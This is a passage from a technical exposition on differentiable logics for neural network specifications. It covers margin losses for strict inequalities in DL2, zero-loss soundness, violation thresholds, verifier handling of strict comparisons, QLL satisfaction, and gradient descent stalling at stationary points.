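Except at exact equality, its loss is max(dog − truck + δ, 0), which is the margin loss for the simpler rule "truck scores above dog". The margin δ was 0.01 when the rule applied only to the images themselves, and 1.0 when it applied to whole neighbourhoods. The two versions therefore differ in margin as well as in the images covered, and some of the drop in the compliance figures quoted earlier may come from the hundredfold larger margin.

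### Not equal

The formula a ≠ b means "a < b or a > b". With margins, the product rule for "or" gives

L(a ≠ b) = max(a − b + ε, 0) · max(b − a + ε, 0).

When a and b differ by less than ε, both factors are positive and the loss is their product, ε² − (a − b)². Otherwise one factor is zero, so the loss is zero. With ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 at equality, 0.0075 at a difference of 0.05, and 0 at a difference of 0.1 or more.

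The slope with respect to a is −2(a − b), which is zero when a = b, where the loss is highest. Gradient descent that starts from a tie therefore never leaves it, and progress near a tie is slow. If we update a and b directly with a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies their difference by 1.2, so the difference takes 26 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1.

A hinge on the distance, max(ε − |a − b|, 0), is zero at the same points and has a slope of size 1 up to equality. From a difference of 0.001, a single step of the same size is enough. At equality this loss has a corner, so training has no direction to follow. Any loss that treats "a above b" and "b above a" alike has this problem, because a symmetric function that is differentiable at its centre is flat there. A tiny random change to a or b breaks the tie.

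DL2's rule for ≠ has no gradient anywhere, but this usually doesn't matter because two computed real numbers are rarely equal. The bigger practical problem is that a ≠ b is so easy to satisfy. Fischer and colleagues mention a network that generates images of galaxies, for which the sum of the inputs should equal the sum of the outputs. The negation of this constraint is that the two sums differ, which is true of almost any input because of small numerical discrepancies. A search for counterexamples therefore ends immediately without finding anything of interest. It would be better to require that the sums differ by at most some tolerance, because the negation is then a strict inequality.

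### Choosing ε

The margin, like the hinge, has the same units as the two terms. If a network predicts distances in kilometres, ε = 0.1 is a margin of 100 metres. If it predicts them in metres, the same ε is a margin of 10 centimetres. Flinkow and colleagues also wrote ε for a small constant in the relative measure they used for fuzzy logics in 2023, but that constant only prevents division by zero.

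For classifiers, the choice of ε also depends on whether the rule compares logits or probabilities. If the correct class's logit is 0.1 higher than a rival's, the correct class is e^0.1 times as probable, or about 10.5% more probable. The difference between the two probabilities depends on the other classes. It is about 0.05 with two classes, but only about 0.001 with 100 classes if the other 99 have equal logits. In the 100-class case, a margin of 0.1 on probabilities is therefore much stricter than the same margin on logits.

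Too large a margin can also make a constraint on a probability impossible to satisfy, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Fischer and colleagues sometimes search for an input whose class probability is above 0.8. A margin of 0.1 would raise the probability needed for zero loss to 0.9, but a margin of 0.25 would raise it to 1.05, so the loss could never reach zero.

Margins can also add up. In another search, the changes to an image had to increase strictly from left to right along a row of 28 pixels, which takes 27 strict comparisons. With ε = 0.1, the changes would have to rise by at least 2.7 along the row, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

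Rounding error sets a lower limit on a useful ε. Suppose the computed slack differs from the true slack by at most e. If the margin loss is zero, the computed slack is at least ε, so the true slack is at least ε − e, which is positive when ε > e. The two exact rules in the table lack this protection because they accept a computed slack of 10⁻⁹ even if the true slack is slightly negative. An engineer worried about rounding may therefore want a margin for non-strict comparisons too.

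The size of e depends on the number format and on the network. Near 16, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000002 apart, and the rounding errors from the many additions and multiplications that produce a logit can add up to more than that. Very small probabilities can also round to the same value. With logits of 20, 2 and 0, the last two probabilities both round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, so the computed probabilities are equal even though the logits differ by 2. Fischer and colleagues compare classes by their logits, and their robustness rule uses log-probabilities for numerical stability.

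### Meeting the margin by rescaling

A network can also meet a logit margin without changing any of its decisions. If training multiplies the last layer's weights and biases by a positive number k, it multiplies every logit by k. The order of the classes stays the same, but the slack is also multiplied by k.

For example, suppose the correct class, dog, has a logit of 1.52 and cat has a logit of 1.50. The slack is 0.02, so with ε = 0.1 the loss is 0.08. Multiplying both logits by 5 gives 7.60 and 7.50, which raises the slack to 0.10 and reduces the loss to zero. The network still predicts dog, and the prediction is no more reliable than before. If these are the only two classes, the probability of dog rises from 0.505 to 0.525.

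Rescaling can't correct a wrong decision. With k = 5, a slack of −0.02 becomes −0.10, and the loss rises from 0.12 to 0.20. But if every decision on the training data is already correct, a large enough k brings the loss to zero on all the data. The prediction loss also encourages this rescaling, because cross-entropy falls as the probabilities of correct answers approach 1. Using probabilities doesn't prevent the problem, since multiplying the logits by just over 10 in the two-class example gives a difference in probability of 0.1.

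One remedy is to divide the slack by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. This gives the distance to the decision boundary, measured in the values that enter that layer, and rescaling the last layer doesn't change it. In many networks, though, training could still increase this distance by scaling up those values in an earlier layer. An engineer who wants to keep small changes to an image from flipping the answer needs a margin measured in the image itself. Neither kind of rescaling changes the distance in the image, so a zero margin loss doesn't show how large that distance is.

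### Strict inequalities in verifiers

A verifier searches for an input that breaks the specification, so it works with the negated formula. Negation swaps strict and non-strict inequalities, so the difficulty now arises when the specification is non-strict. For example, to check that y ≤ c throughout a region, the verifier has to look for an input with y > c.

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the Marabou verifier as a program that checks whether a set of linear and non-linear constraints has a solution. According to a comment in an undated change to the code of CAISAR, a platform that passes specifications to verifiers, Marabou did not support > or <. The change therefore negates the specification and then replaces y > c with y ≥ c + 0.00001. The new comparison implies the old one, but the reverse is false because y can exceed c by less than 0.00001. The comment incorrectly describes the two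 as equivalent.

Here a margin can hide a violation, which is the opposite of its effect in training. Suppose the specification is y ≤ c and the largest output in the region is c + 0.000004. The specification is false, but no input satisfies y ≥ c + 0.00001, so the tool would report that it holds. An error this small will rarely matter for logits, but the proof only shows that y < c + 0.00001. The engineer can correct for this by asking the tool to check y ≤ c − 0.00001, which turns the query into y ≥ c. If that query has no solution, y is below c everywhere in the region. However, the tool may raise a false alarm when y equals c exactly. The code doesn't handle ≠, and negating an equality triggers an error.

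Vehicle is a language in which engineers write a specification once and compile it into both a training loss and queries for a verifier. *Vehicle* (2024) presents these queries as equivalent to the specification, meaning that a network satisfies the specification if and only if no query has a solution. For a rule such as "for every x, f(x) ≥ 0.5", this requires a query with the strict comparison f(x) < 0.5. If the verifier accepts only non-strict comparisons, the query must either include equality or leave out a narrow band below 0.5, so the equivalence fails at the boundary. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes an algorithm, implemented in Vehicle, that compiles specifications into VNN-LIB, a low-level query format, and calls it "numerically sound". That claim is about the compilation, so a verifier may still handle strict comparisons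 differently.

The Vehicle manual's page *Verifying a specification* lists non-linear terms, alternating quantifiers and unsupported network layers among the limits of verification, but not strict inequalities. Vehicle can print its queries, so an engineer who cares about the boundary case can check which comparison the verifier receives. According to the manual, verification also takes longer the closer a network lies to the boundary of a query. This is a practical reason to train with a margin even when the specification is non-strict, although a margin gained only by rescaling the logits probably won't make the proof easier.

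## Why can a satisfied specification still have a positive loss?

When a strict comparison holds by less than ε, its slack is in the margin band, and its loss is positive even though the comparison is true. In a specification with several comparisons, one comparison in its margin band can make the whole formula's loss positive, and the connectives determine how large that loss is.

### A zero loss implies truth

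After the rewriting rules have pushed every "not" into an atom, a formula is built from atoms with only "and" and "or". Non-strict atoms use the plain hinge, strict atoms use the hinge with margin ε, and a ≠ b stands for "a < b or a > b". If the loss of such a formula is zero, the formula is true. The proof is the earlier induction with one new step, for the strict atom. If max(a − b + ε, 0) = 0, then b ≥ a + ε, so b > a. As before, a zero sum means that both parts of an "and" have zero loss, and a zero product means that at least one part of an "or" does. By the induction hypothesis, the parts with zero loss are true, so the whole formula is true.

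The converse, that a satisfied specification has zero loss, fails only at the step for strict inequalities. The loss for a < b is zero only when b ≥ a + ε, which b > a does not imply. The steps for "and" and "or" still hold in the converse. If true parts always had zero loss, a true "A and B" would have loss 0 + 0, and the loss of a true "A or B" would be a product with a zero factor.

The tightened formula has b ≥ a + ε in place of every strict atom b > a. The same induction shows that the loss is zero exactly when the tightened formula is true. A satisfied specification therefore has a positive loss exactly when its tightened version is false. A true "and" has a positive loss if any of its parts does, whereas a true "or" has one only if all of them do. In the controller rule, the loss is zero if one command scores at least ε above the forbidden command, however low the others score.

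Ślusarz and colleagues prove the soundness of DL2 by a similar induction, although their printed proof omits the case for "or". They also call DL2 incomplete in a section heading but don't discuss its completeness. A margin can't be why they call it incomplete, because they keep the published ξ rule. In 2022, Ślusarz and colleagues had defined soundness to mean that the loss is zero if and only if the formula is true. By that definition, DL2 with a margin is unsound, even though a zero loss still proves the formula.

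### Several comparisons joined by "and"

Let ε = 0.1 from here on, unless another value is given. Suppose a network gives the logits (2.0, 1.95, 0.5) and class 1 is correct. The ranking rule is "z₁ > z₂ and z₁ > z₃". Both comparisons hold, with slacks of 0.05 and 1.5, but the first slack is 0.05 less than ε, so the loss is 0.05 + 0 = 0.05. Its gradient is (−1, 1, 0), so training keeps raising z₁ and lowering z₂ until they are 0.1 apart.

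With more classes, the losses of several true atoms can add up, so a true formula can have a larger loss than a false one. The total for a true "and" of n strict atoms is below nε. With 100 classes there are 99 atoms, and the total is below 9.9. If ten rivals trail the correct class by 0.05 each and the rest are far behind, the rule holds and the loss is 0.5. If a single rival leads by 0.05 and the rest are far behind, the rule fails but the loss is 0.15. Someone who picked the network with the lower logical loss would pick the one that breaks the rule.

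Margins can also conflict with each other. The formula "x > 0 and 0.1 > x" is true for every x strictly between 0 and 0.1, but its loss is

L(x) = max(0.1 − x, 0) + max(x, 0).

For any x from 0 to 0.1, the two loss terms add up to 0.1. At x = 0.05, for example, the loss is 0.05 + 0.05. Outside this range the total is larger, so no x reaches zero loss, which makes a satisfiable specification look impossible to satisfy. The tightened formula is unsatisfiable because it requires both x ≥ 0.1 and x ≤ 0, although either atom alone could reach zero loss.

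The flat bottom of this loss includes the endpoints 0 and 0.1, where the formula is false. The loss there is the same as at 0.05, so we can't tell from a minimal loss whether a search has found a solution.

With a margin of ε, an open interval of width w allows a zero loss only if w is at least 2ε. Otherwise the lowest loss is 2ε − w. One of the test queries of Fischer and colleagues asks for a list of numbers whose sum lies strictly between 1000 and 1001. With the ξ rule, every run found a solution. With a margin of 0.5, only a sum of exactly 1000.5 would have zero loss. With a margin of 0.6, the loss could never fall below 0.2, so every run would continue until the time limit. Some of their other queries did reach the time limit, and they say it is unknown whether those have solutions. If a margin were used, another possible explanation would be that solutions exist but all lie in the margin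 band.

Sometimes no network at all can reach zero. The rule of Fischer and colleagues that limits how fast the logits may change has the form

‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ < C · ‖z − z′‖.

With a margin ε, the loss can be zero only if C · ‖z − z′‖ is at least ε, whatever the network outputs. If ε = 0.1 and C = 1, two inputs less than 0.1 apart always have a positive loss, even if the network's output is constant and therefore satisfies the rule for every pair of distinct inputs. If C = 0.1, one of the values used for handwritten digits, the inputs must be at least 1 apart for the loss to be zero. Writing the rule with ≤ instead of < removes the need for a margin and makes the rule satisfiable when the two inputs are equal, where the strict version becomes 0 < 0.

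### A true "or" with an unbounded loss

Suppose one part of an "or" is true with a loss of 0.05, and the other is false with a loss of 100. The formula is true, but the product rule gives it a loss of 5. If the loss of the false part rises to 1,000,000, the formula's loss rises to 50,000. The loss of a true formula therefore has no upper bound under the product rule.

Another test query of Fischer and colleagues, which asks for an x with x < −c or x > c, gives similar numbers. For c = 50, the point x = 50.05 satisfies the query, but with a margin the two parts have losses of 100.15 and 0.05, so the query's loss, which is their product, is about 5.01. For c = 4,096, a value they tried, the loss at x = c + 0.05 would be about 410. Under the ξ rule, the loss is zero in both cases.

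In the example with losses of 0.05 and 100, nearly all of the gradient also goes into widening a comparison that already holds. The slope for the true part is 100 times what it would be if that atom stood alone, while the slope for the false part is multiplied by 0.05. A search can close the remaining gap of 0.05 with one small step. But in training with a fixed λ, a single input like this can far outweigh the prediction loss, even though the network satisfies the rule there.

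A margin can also make both parts of an "or" impossible to satisfy. Fischer and colleagues required the total probability p of each of 20 families of classes to be either below a small threshold τ or above 1 − τ. If τ is 0.05, a margin of 0.1 would require p to be at most −0.05 or at least 1.05. The lowest possible loss for each family is then 0.05 × 1.05 = 0.0525, at p = 0 and p = 1. A network that puts all its probability on one family satisfies the original rule but still has a total loss of 20 × 0.0525 = 1.05. A zero loss is possible only if the margin is no larger than τ.

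If we use the minimum for "or" instead, the loss in the example with 0.05 and 100 is 0.05. If we also use the maximum for "and", every true formula has a loss below ε, because a true atom has a loss below ε, the maximum of two such losses is also below ε, and the minimum is no greater than the loss of whichever part is true. A loss of ε or more then proves that the formula is false. With the minimum for "or" but the sum for "and", the bound is ε times the number of strict atoms.

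The minimum and maximum put a limit on the loss of a true formula, but they don't bring it to zero. For "x > 0 and 0.1 > x", the maximum gives a loss of 0.05 at x = 0.05 and a higher loss at every other x.

### A formula and its negation

The table gives the losses of a ≤ b and of its negation, a > b, for different values of a − b, along with the loss of "a ≤ b or a > b", which is true for all real numbers.

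| a − b | True comparison | L(a ≤ b) | L(a > b) | L(a ≤ b or a > b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | a ≤ b | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0 | a ≤ b | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | a > b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | a > b | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | a > b | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When a − b lies strictly between 0 and ε, as when a exceeds b by 0.05, neither the formula nor its negation has zero loss. So "A or not A", which is true whatever A is, can have a positive loss. If an engineer also adds a margin of ε to a ≤ b to guard against rounding, this range widens to between −ε and ε.

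A formula and its negation can't both have zero loss, because the theorem would then make both true. But a positive loss for one does not show that the other is true. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, describe zero in DL2 as absolute truth and any positive value as a degree of falsehood. Their description fits the published ξ rule, under which exactly one of A and "not A" has zero loss. It does not fit a rule with a margin, because a strict comparison that holds by 0.05 and a non-strict one that fails by 0.05 can both have a loss of 0.05.

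A numerical rule for "not" can cause the same problem without any margin. *Differentiable Logics*, a page of Vehicle's manual, shows users how to define their own logic. Its example gives "not A" the loss 1 / L(A). If a exceeds b by 2, "not (a ≤ b)" is true but has a loss of 0.5. The loss shrinks as the gap grows, to 0.01 at a gap of 100, but never reaches zero. Rewriting the formula as a > b avoids this. The example's rules for = and ≠ are also unsafe to copy. The loss for x = y is −|x − y|, which falls as x and y move apart, and the loss for x ≠ y is |x − y|, which is zero when they are equal.

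### Searching for a zero of the negated formula

To find a counterexample to a specification φ, we minimise the loss of "not φ". Fischer and colleagues use their exactness theorem to show that an input that minimises this loss is a counterexample whenever one exists. If the loss includes a margin, a counterexample can have a positive loss.

Suppose the specification φ is a ≤ b throughout a region, and the worst input violates it by 0.04. The loss of the negation, a > b, is 0.06 at that input and higher everywhere else. A program that reports a counterexample only when this loss reaches zero will report none, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that φ holds. Zero loss still guarantees that the formula being tested is satisfied, but because that formula is now the negation, the guarantee prevents false alarms rather than false assurances about φ.

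Alternatively, the search can look for the input that maximizes the loss of φ itself, as *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* describes. This works in the example, where the loss of a ≤ b at the worst input is 0.04, correctly indicating a violation. But if the specification is b > a and b exceeds a by 0.06 at the worst input, the specification holds and the loss is still 0.04, so a program that treats any positive loss as a violation raises a false alarm.

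| Test for a counterexample | Specification b > a | Specification a ≤ b |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the negation is zero | No error | Misses violations smaller than ε |
| Loss of the specification is positive | False alarm if it holds by less than ε | No error |

If a specification is a single comparison, either it or its negation is non-strict, and the engineer can avoid both errors by testing the non-strict one. This doesn't work when a specification mixes strict and non-strict comparisons, because its negation mixes them too.

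Training is less affected when the search fails to reach zero loss. Fischer and colleagues take the best input the search has found, whether or not its loss is zero, and update the weights using the loss of φ at that input. In the first example that loss is 0.04, so training still reduces the violation. A margin in the negated formula can even help, because without one the search loses its gradient as soon as a exceeds b. With ε = 0.1, the search can continue until the violation reaches 0.1, which gives training a clearer counterexample.

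### Letting ε shrink to zero

As with a single comparison, every point where the formula is true gets zero loss once ε is no larger than the smallest slack among the strict atoms that hold there. For "x > 0 and 0.1 > x", the result is:

| ε | Values of x with zero loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.05 only |
| 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.099 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.1, including both ends |

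For every positive ε, the loss is positive at some points that satisfy the formula, but setting ε = 0 makes the loss zero at two points where the formula is false. At x = 0, the loss equals ε for every ε in the table, so it is correctly positive when ε is positive but approaches zero as ε does.

The limiting loss can even be zero for a contradiction. The formula "x > 0 and 0 > x" has no solution, and with a margin of ε its loss is at least 2ε. As ε goes to zero, the loss becomes |x|, which is zero at x = 0. The example logic in the Vehicle manual gives this result because it uses the same hinge for strict and non-strict comparisons. The manual notes this and says that users can define the two differently.

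Reducing ε during training doesn't solve the problem either, because the slack may shrink at the same rate. If the slack is always half of ε, the comparison is true at every step but its loss is never zero.

### When one direction is enough

An engineer who accepts a network's output whenever the logical loss is zero needs a sound loss, but it can be incomplete. An unsound loss can be zero when the specification is violated, so the engineer could put an unsafe output into use. A positive loss on a satisfied specification usually leads only to more training and perhaps some lost accuracy.

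An engineer who takes the absence of a zero to mean that there is no counterexample needs the loss of the negated formula to be zero at every violation. The plain hinge loss guarantees this. It may also be zero at some inputs that satisfy the specification, but only where the two sides of a strict inequality in the negated formula are equal, and checking the formula at those inputs would rule them out as counterexamples. The search can still miss a zero that exists.

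A false alarm can lead an engineer to weaken a requirement that the network may already meet. With a margin of 0.1, for example, no amount of training can bring the loss of "x > 0 and 0.1 > x" to zero, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that the requirement is impossible and relax it.

Capucci and colleagues think it unreasonable for two nearly identical functions to receive opposite verdicts. The margin loss gives such cases similar values, such as 0.099 for a slack of 0.001 and 0.101 for a slack of −0.001. On this view, a positive loss for a barely true comparison is useful because it shows that the network is close to breaking the rule. That is a good reason to train with a margin. But a controller either issues a forbidden command or doesn't, so the engineer still needs a yes-or-no answer.

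### Checking the original formula

A program can solve this in practice by searching with the loss and then evaluating the original formula at the point found. This adds little computation, because computing the loss already requires both sides of every comparison. The program makes each comparison as written in the specification, without ε, and combines the results with the ordinary "and" and "or". It should stop when the formula is true, whatever the loss.

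For "x > 0 and 0.1 > x", gradient descent from x = −0.25 with a step size of 0.1 moves to −0.15, −0.05 and then 0.05. The loss falls from 0.35 to 0.1 and stays there, because the gradient at 0.05 is zero. A program that stops only at zero loss therefore runs until its time limit, even though 0.05 is a correct answer. Checking the formula directly lets the program stop there. If the search ends at x = 0 instead, the check correctly rejects the point, and the program can restart from a different point or reduce ε.

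The same check finds the counterexample that violates a ≤ b by 0.04, because a > b there. The training loss can keep the margin, but it makes sense during training to record the share of inputs at which the formula holds separately from the average logical loss.

A direct check covers one input at a time. For rules that begin with "for every", Flinkow and colleagues (2024) search for counterexamples during training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each one. They then run a verifier on the trained network.

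Dropping ε from the check also removes the protection ε gave against rounding error. For a strict comparison, the check should still require the computed slack to exceed that error, but this threshold can be far smaller than 0.1.

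## What does a small but non-zero loss guarantee?

Capucci and colleagues object to DL2's theorem because training almost never reaches a loss of exactly zero. They also object that the theorem doesn't explain why, in experiments, lowering the loss makes networks obey their specifications more often.

The results of Fischer and colleagues support the first objection, at least for averages over a data set. In 15 of 16 supervised experiments, networks trained with DL2 still broke the constraint on some test cases. Fischer and colleagues proved that each such case has a positive loss, so the average loss was positive too. The constraint satisfied least often required a network's output to change evenly along the line between two images. Networks satisfied it in 42.19% of cases for handwritten digits and 53.16% for clothing.

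A margin on every atom answers much of this, because truth then follows from any loss below a known positive number.

### A threshold for each formula

So far only strict atoms have had a margin. If non-strict atoms get the same margin, b > a and b ≥ a both have the loss max(a − b + ε, 0). When b > a is false, a is at least b, so the loss is at least ε. When b ≥ a is false, the loss is more than ε. A loss below ε therefore proves the comparison, whether it is strict or not.

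For larger formulas, define a threshold T by three rules:

T(atom) = ε

T(A and B) = the smaller of T(A) and T(B)

T(A or B) = T(A) · T(B)

Any loss below the threshold T implies that the formula is true. We derive this from DL2's sum and product; it is not a theorem from the DL2 paper. We prove by induction that every false formula has a loss of at least T, as we have just seen for atoms.

- **"And".** If "A and B" is false, at least one part is false, say A. Then L(A) + L(B) ≥ L(A) ≥ T(A), which is at least the smaller threshold.
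- **"Or".** If "A or B" is false, both parts are false, so L(A) · L(B) ≥ T(A) · T(B).

With ε = 0.1, the thresholds for three earlier examples are:

| Formula | Structure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking rule, 10 classes | 9 atoms joined by "and" | 0.1 |
| (z₁ ≥ z₂) and (z₁ ≥ z₃ or z₃ ≤ 0) | one atom "and" a pair joined by "or" | 0.01 |
| Controller rule, 5 commands | 4 atoms joined by "or" | 0.0001 |

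The logits (2.0, 1.95, 0.5) satisfy the ranking rule for class 1 and have a loss of 0.05. The zero-loss theorem doesn't cover this case, but we can still confirm that the rule holds because the loss is below the threshold of 0.1.

For a single strict atom, the new test is exact because the loss is below ε if and only if b > a. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility argument, because the points where a continuous loss is below ε form an open set, as do the points where b > a.

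For an "and" of several atoms, a loss below the threshold still proves the formula, but a true formula can have a loss too high to pass the test. In the earlier example of ten rivals close behind the correct class, the formula is true but its loss is 0.5, well above the threshold. If "and" is translated as the maximum and "or" as the minimum, the threshold is ε for every formula. If all the atoms are also strict, the test is exact, since every true formula has a loss below ε.

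A small loss also shows by how much a formula holds. If several atoms joined by "and" have a total loss of 0.03 and ε is 0.1, each atom holds by at least 0.07. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) calls this kind of tightened formula a δ-strengthening, in which t > δ replaces t > 0 and t ≥ δ replaces t ≥ 0. To protect against a rounding error of up to e in each slack, we can replace ε with ε − e in the threshold rules. For the controller rule, an e of 0.001 lowers the threshold from 0.0001 to about 0.000096.

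### Thresholds for "or"

The threshold for "or" depends heavily on units. For four atoms, it is 0.0001 when ε = 0.1 and 16 when ε = 2. So we can't call a loss of 0.01 small without knowing the formula and the margin.

The product can also be needlessly strict, because it allows for every part of an "or" to be only just false at once, which may be impossible. Take the rule that the probability p of a family of classes must be below 0.05 or above 0.95, with ε = 0.02. The threshold is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But p can't be close to both limits. When p breaks the rule, the loss is

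(p − 0.03) · (0.97 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, where it is 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.0184. Any loss below 0.0184 therefore proves the rule, a threshold 46 times as large as the general one. The same number works for all 20 families joined by "and".

### Why every atom needs the margin

Without margins, no positive threshold t is small enough that a loss below t guarantees the specification holds. When a exceeds b by t/2, the atom a ≤ b is false, but its loss is only t/2. DL2's published rule for strict comparisons has the same problem, because it adds its constant ξ only when the two sides are exactly equal. The constant K from software testing does provide a threshold, because it is added to the loss of every violated atom, but it also makes the loss discontinuous at the point where an atom becomes false.

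A formula loses its threshold if even one atom lacks a margin. In an "and", that atom can fail by a tiny amount while the other parts have zero loss, so the formula is false but its loss is tiny. In an "or", the atom's tiny loss multiplies the losses of the other parts, so the product can be tiny too. Margins on strict atoms alone are enough for the zero-loss theorem, but the threshold rule also needs them on non-strict atoms. With these extra margins, a true non-strict comparison can have a positive loss. For example, when a = b, the comparison b ≥ a is true but has loss ε.

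Equalities need a further change. With a margin on both of the inequalities that make up a = b, the loss is never below 2ε, even when a and b are equal, so it can never pass the test. The engineer has to state a tolerance κ and require |a − b| ≤ κ instead. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) relaxes equations in the same way, replacing f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ. With margins, the loss of the relaxed rule is

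max(a − b − κ + ε, 0) + max(b − a − κ + ε, 0).

As long as κ is more than ε/2, this loss is below ε exactly when |a − b| < κ. In the galaxy image example, the input and output should have equal sums. If κ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a difference of 0.95 between the sums gives a loss of 0.05. Because this loss is below ε, it proves that the sums differ by less than 1, but not that they are equal.

### From one input to a data set

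For a single input, a program can simply evaluate the formula. The threshold is more useful when only an average loss is available, as in many training logs. Each input that violates the formula contributes at least T to the total and no input contributes less than zero, so

share of inputs that violate the formula ≤ mean logical loss / T.

When every violation has at least a fixed minimum loss, Markov's inequality turns a small mean loss into a limit on the number of violations. Suppose a network has a mean loss of 0.002 on 10,000 images under the ranking rule, with ε = 0.1. The total loss is 20, and each violation adds at least 0.1, so at most 200 images, or 2%, violate the rule. If the mean is below 0.00001, the total is below 0.1 and no image violates the rule.

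The bound is useless once the mean loss reaches T, because it then allows every input to be a violation. This can happen even when there are no violations. If two rivals trail the correct class by 0.05 on every image, each image has a loss of 0.1 and the bound is 100%. A single outlier with a loss of 100 among 1,000 images is also enough to bring the mean to 0.1. For the controller rule, whose threshold is 0.0001, a mean of 0.002 gives a bound of 2,000%. The mean would have to be 0.000002 to guarantee that at most 2% of inputs violate that rule.

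The margin used for this calculation need not be the one used in training. Suppose a single strict comparison holds by 0.5 on 990 inputs and fails by 0.2 on the other 10, so that the true share of violations is 1%. The bound depends on ε as follows:

| ε | Mean loss | Bound on violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0021 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.507 | 50.7% |

A small margin makes the threshold low compared with the losses of the violations, while a large margin gives a positive loss to inputs that satisfy the comparison. All four bounds are valid, so the engineer can compute several and keep the lowest. Anyone who has the individual losses can get a tighter result by counting those that reach T or by checking the formula directly.

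The bound also partly answers the second objection of Capucci and colleagues, because with margins, lowering the average loss lowers the upper limit on the share of images that violate the rule. Without margins, the average could be low even if all 10,000 images violated the rule by a millionth each.

The share of inputs that violate the specification can rise without exceeding the upper bound, even when the total loss falls. If training replaces one violation that has a loss of 1.0 with five that have a loss of 0.15 each, the total falls to 0.75 while the number of violations rises from one to five. The bound also covers only the inputs used to compute the loss.

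### A graded notion of satisfaction

Capucci and colleagues give every value of the loss a logical meaning instead of looking for a cut-off. Losses in their quantitative linear logic (QLL) can be negative. Every proof in QLL has a number called its validity. Each axiom starts with a value between 0 and infinity, and each rule combines the values of its premises by a fixed operation, such as multiplication. The provability of a formula is the highest validity of any of its proofs.

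To connect this with a network, they fix an input x and add the network's outputs there as axioms, so that an output z gets the value e^(−z). Their adequacy theorem (Theorem 6.4) then amounts to

e^(−loss) = satisfaction = provability.

A loss of 0 corresponds to a satisfaction of 1, a loss of 0.7 to about 0.50, and a loss of −0.7 to about 2.01. The first equality holds by definition, and the second is the theorem, which is proved by induction on the structure of the formula.

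The earlier dog photo has logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −0.5 for truck. In QLL, "dog scores at least as high as cat" has a loss of 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so its satisfaction is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. This is also the ratio of dog's softmax probability to cat's, 0.36 to 0.59. "Dog scores at least as high as truck" has a loss of −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 and a satisfaction of about 7.39.

By definition, satisfaction rises as the loss falls, so this is weak evidence that training improves compliance. The link to provability is more informative because it lets an engineer use the rules of a proof system to reason about losses. For example, a single proof with validity 0.9 shows that the loss is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so the engineer doesn't need to search for other proofs to establish that bound.

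The theorem assumes that the loss uses QLL's own operations, so it doesn't apply to DL2. It also relies on an additional proof rule whose logical status Capucci and colleagues call a pressing puzzle. It covers only propositional specifications, at one labelled data point and one input x. These can include a "for every" over a finite set, which abbreviates a long "and", but not over a continuous region. In training, a search outside the logic chooses x, and the theorem applies to whichever x it returns.

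### Why a graded value is not a verdict

Capucci and colleagues also give a yes-or-no reading, in which a network satisfies a specification if its provability is above zero. But provability is e^(−loss), which is positive for every finite loss, and comparisons between finite logits always have finite losses. On this reading, the network satisfies "dog scores at least as high as cat" even though it predicts cat.

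A stricter cut-off requires a satisfaction of at least 1, which means a loss of at most 0. The soundness theorem of Flinkow and colleagues justifies this cut-off only when "and" and "or" are the maximum and minimum. In one of the smooth versions, the satisfaction of the ranking rule is the probability of the correct class divided by the total probability of all other classes. If the correct class has probability 0.4 and two rivals have 0.3 each, the rule holds but its satisfaction is only 0.67, so it misses the cut-off. The smooth "or" can make the more dangerous error of passing a rule that fails. Two comparisons that each fail by 0.3 have a satisfaction of 0.74 each, but joining them with "or" gives 1.48.

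The size of the satisfaction value is also hard to interpret. Doubling every logit raises the satisfaction of "dog scores at least as high as truck" from 7.39 to 54.6 without changing any of the network's classifications. A difference in satisfaction between two networks may therefore reflect only the scale of their logits.

Flinkow and colleagues, who tested QLL in training, acknowledge that they prove no rigorous bounds linking the loss at test time to the original specification. They would value such bounds because verification takes far more computation than training, and they expect that proving them will require a version of QLL with quantifiers. The threshold rule gives such a bound for DL2 with margins, but only at inputs where the loss has been computed.

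## Why can gradient descent stall before the loss reaches zero?

The rules of a differentiable logic determine where the loss is zero, but not whether gradient descent can get there. Each step follows the gradient at the current point, so training stops at any point where the gradient is zero (a stationary point), even if a solution lies nearby. DL2's exactness theorem doesn't rule out stationary points with a positive loss, and even very simple formulas can have them.

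### Flat points and traps

Take the formula "x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1". Between the two regions both atoms are false, with losses x + 1 and 1 − x, so the product rule gives

L(x) = (x + 1)(1 − x) = 1 − x².

The slope is −2x. It is zero at x = 0, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, although x = −1 and x = 1 are both solutions.

A slight random change is enough to break the tie, as with the loss for a ≠ b. With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent starting at 0.01 reaches a solution after 12 steps.

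Other formulas produce local minima that gradient descent can't escape with a small nudge. The formula "(x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 3) and x ≥ 1" is true exactly when x ≥ 3. Below 0 its loss is 1 − x, which falls as x grows. Between 0 and 1 the loss is x(3 − x) + (1 − x), which rises as x grows. So x = 0 is a local minimum with a loss of 1, and with small steps every start below 1.5 ends there. The equivalent formula x ≥ 3 has the loss max(3 − x, 0), which is also exact but leads to a solution from any starting point.

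The usual remedy is to restart from a different point. When Flinkow and colleagues search for counterexamples, they run PGD with 20 or 30 steps and two or three restarts, depending on the data set.

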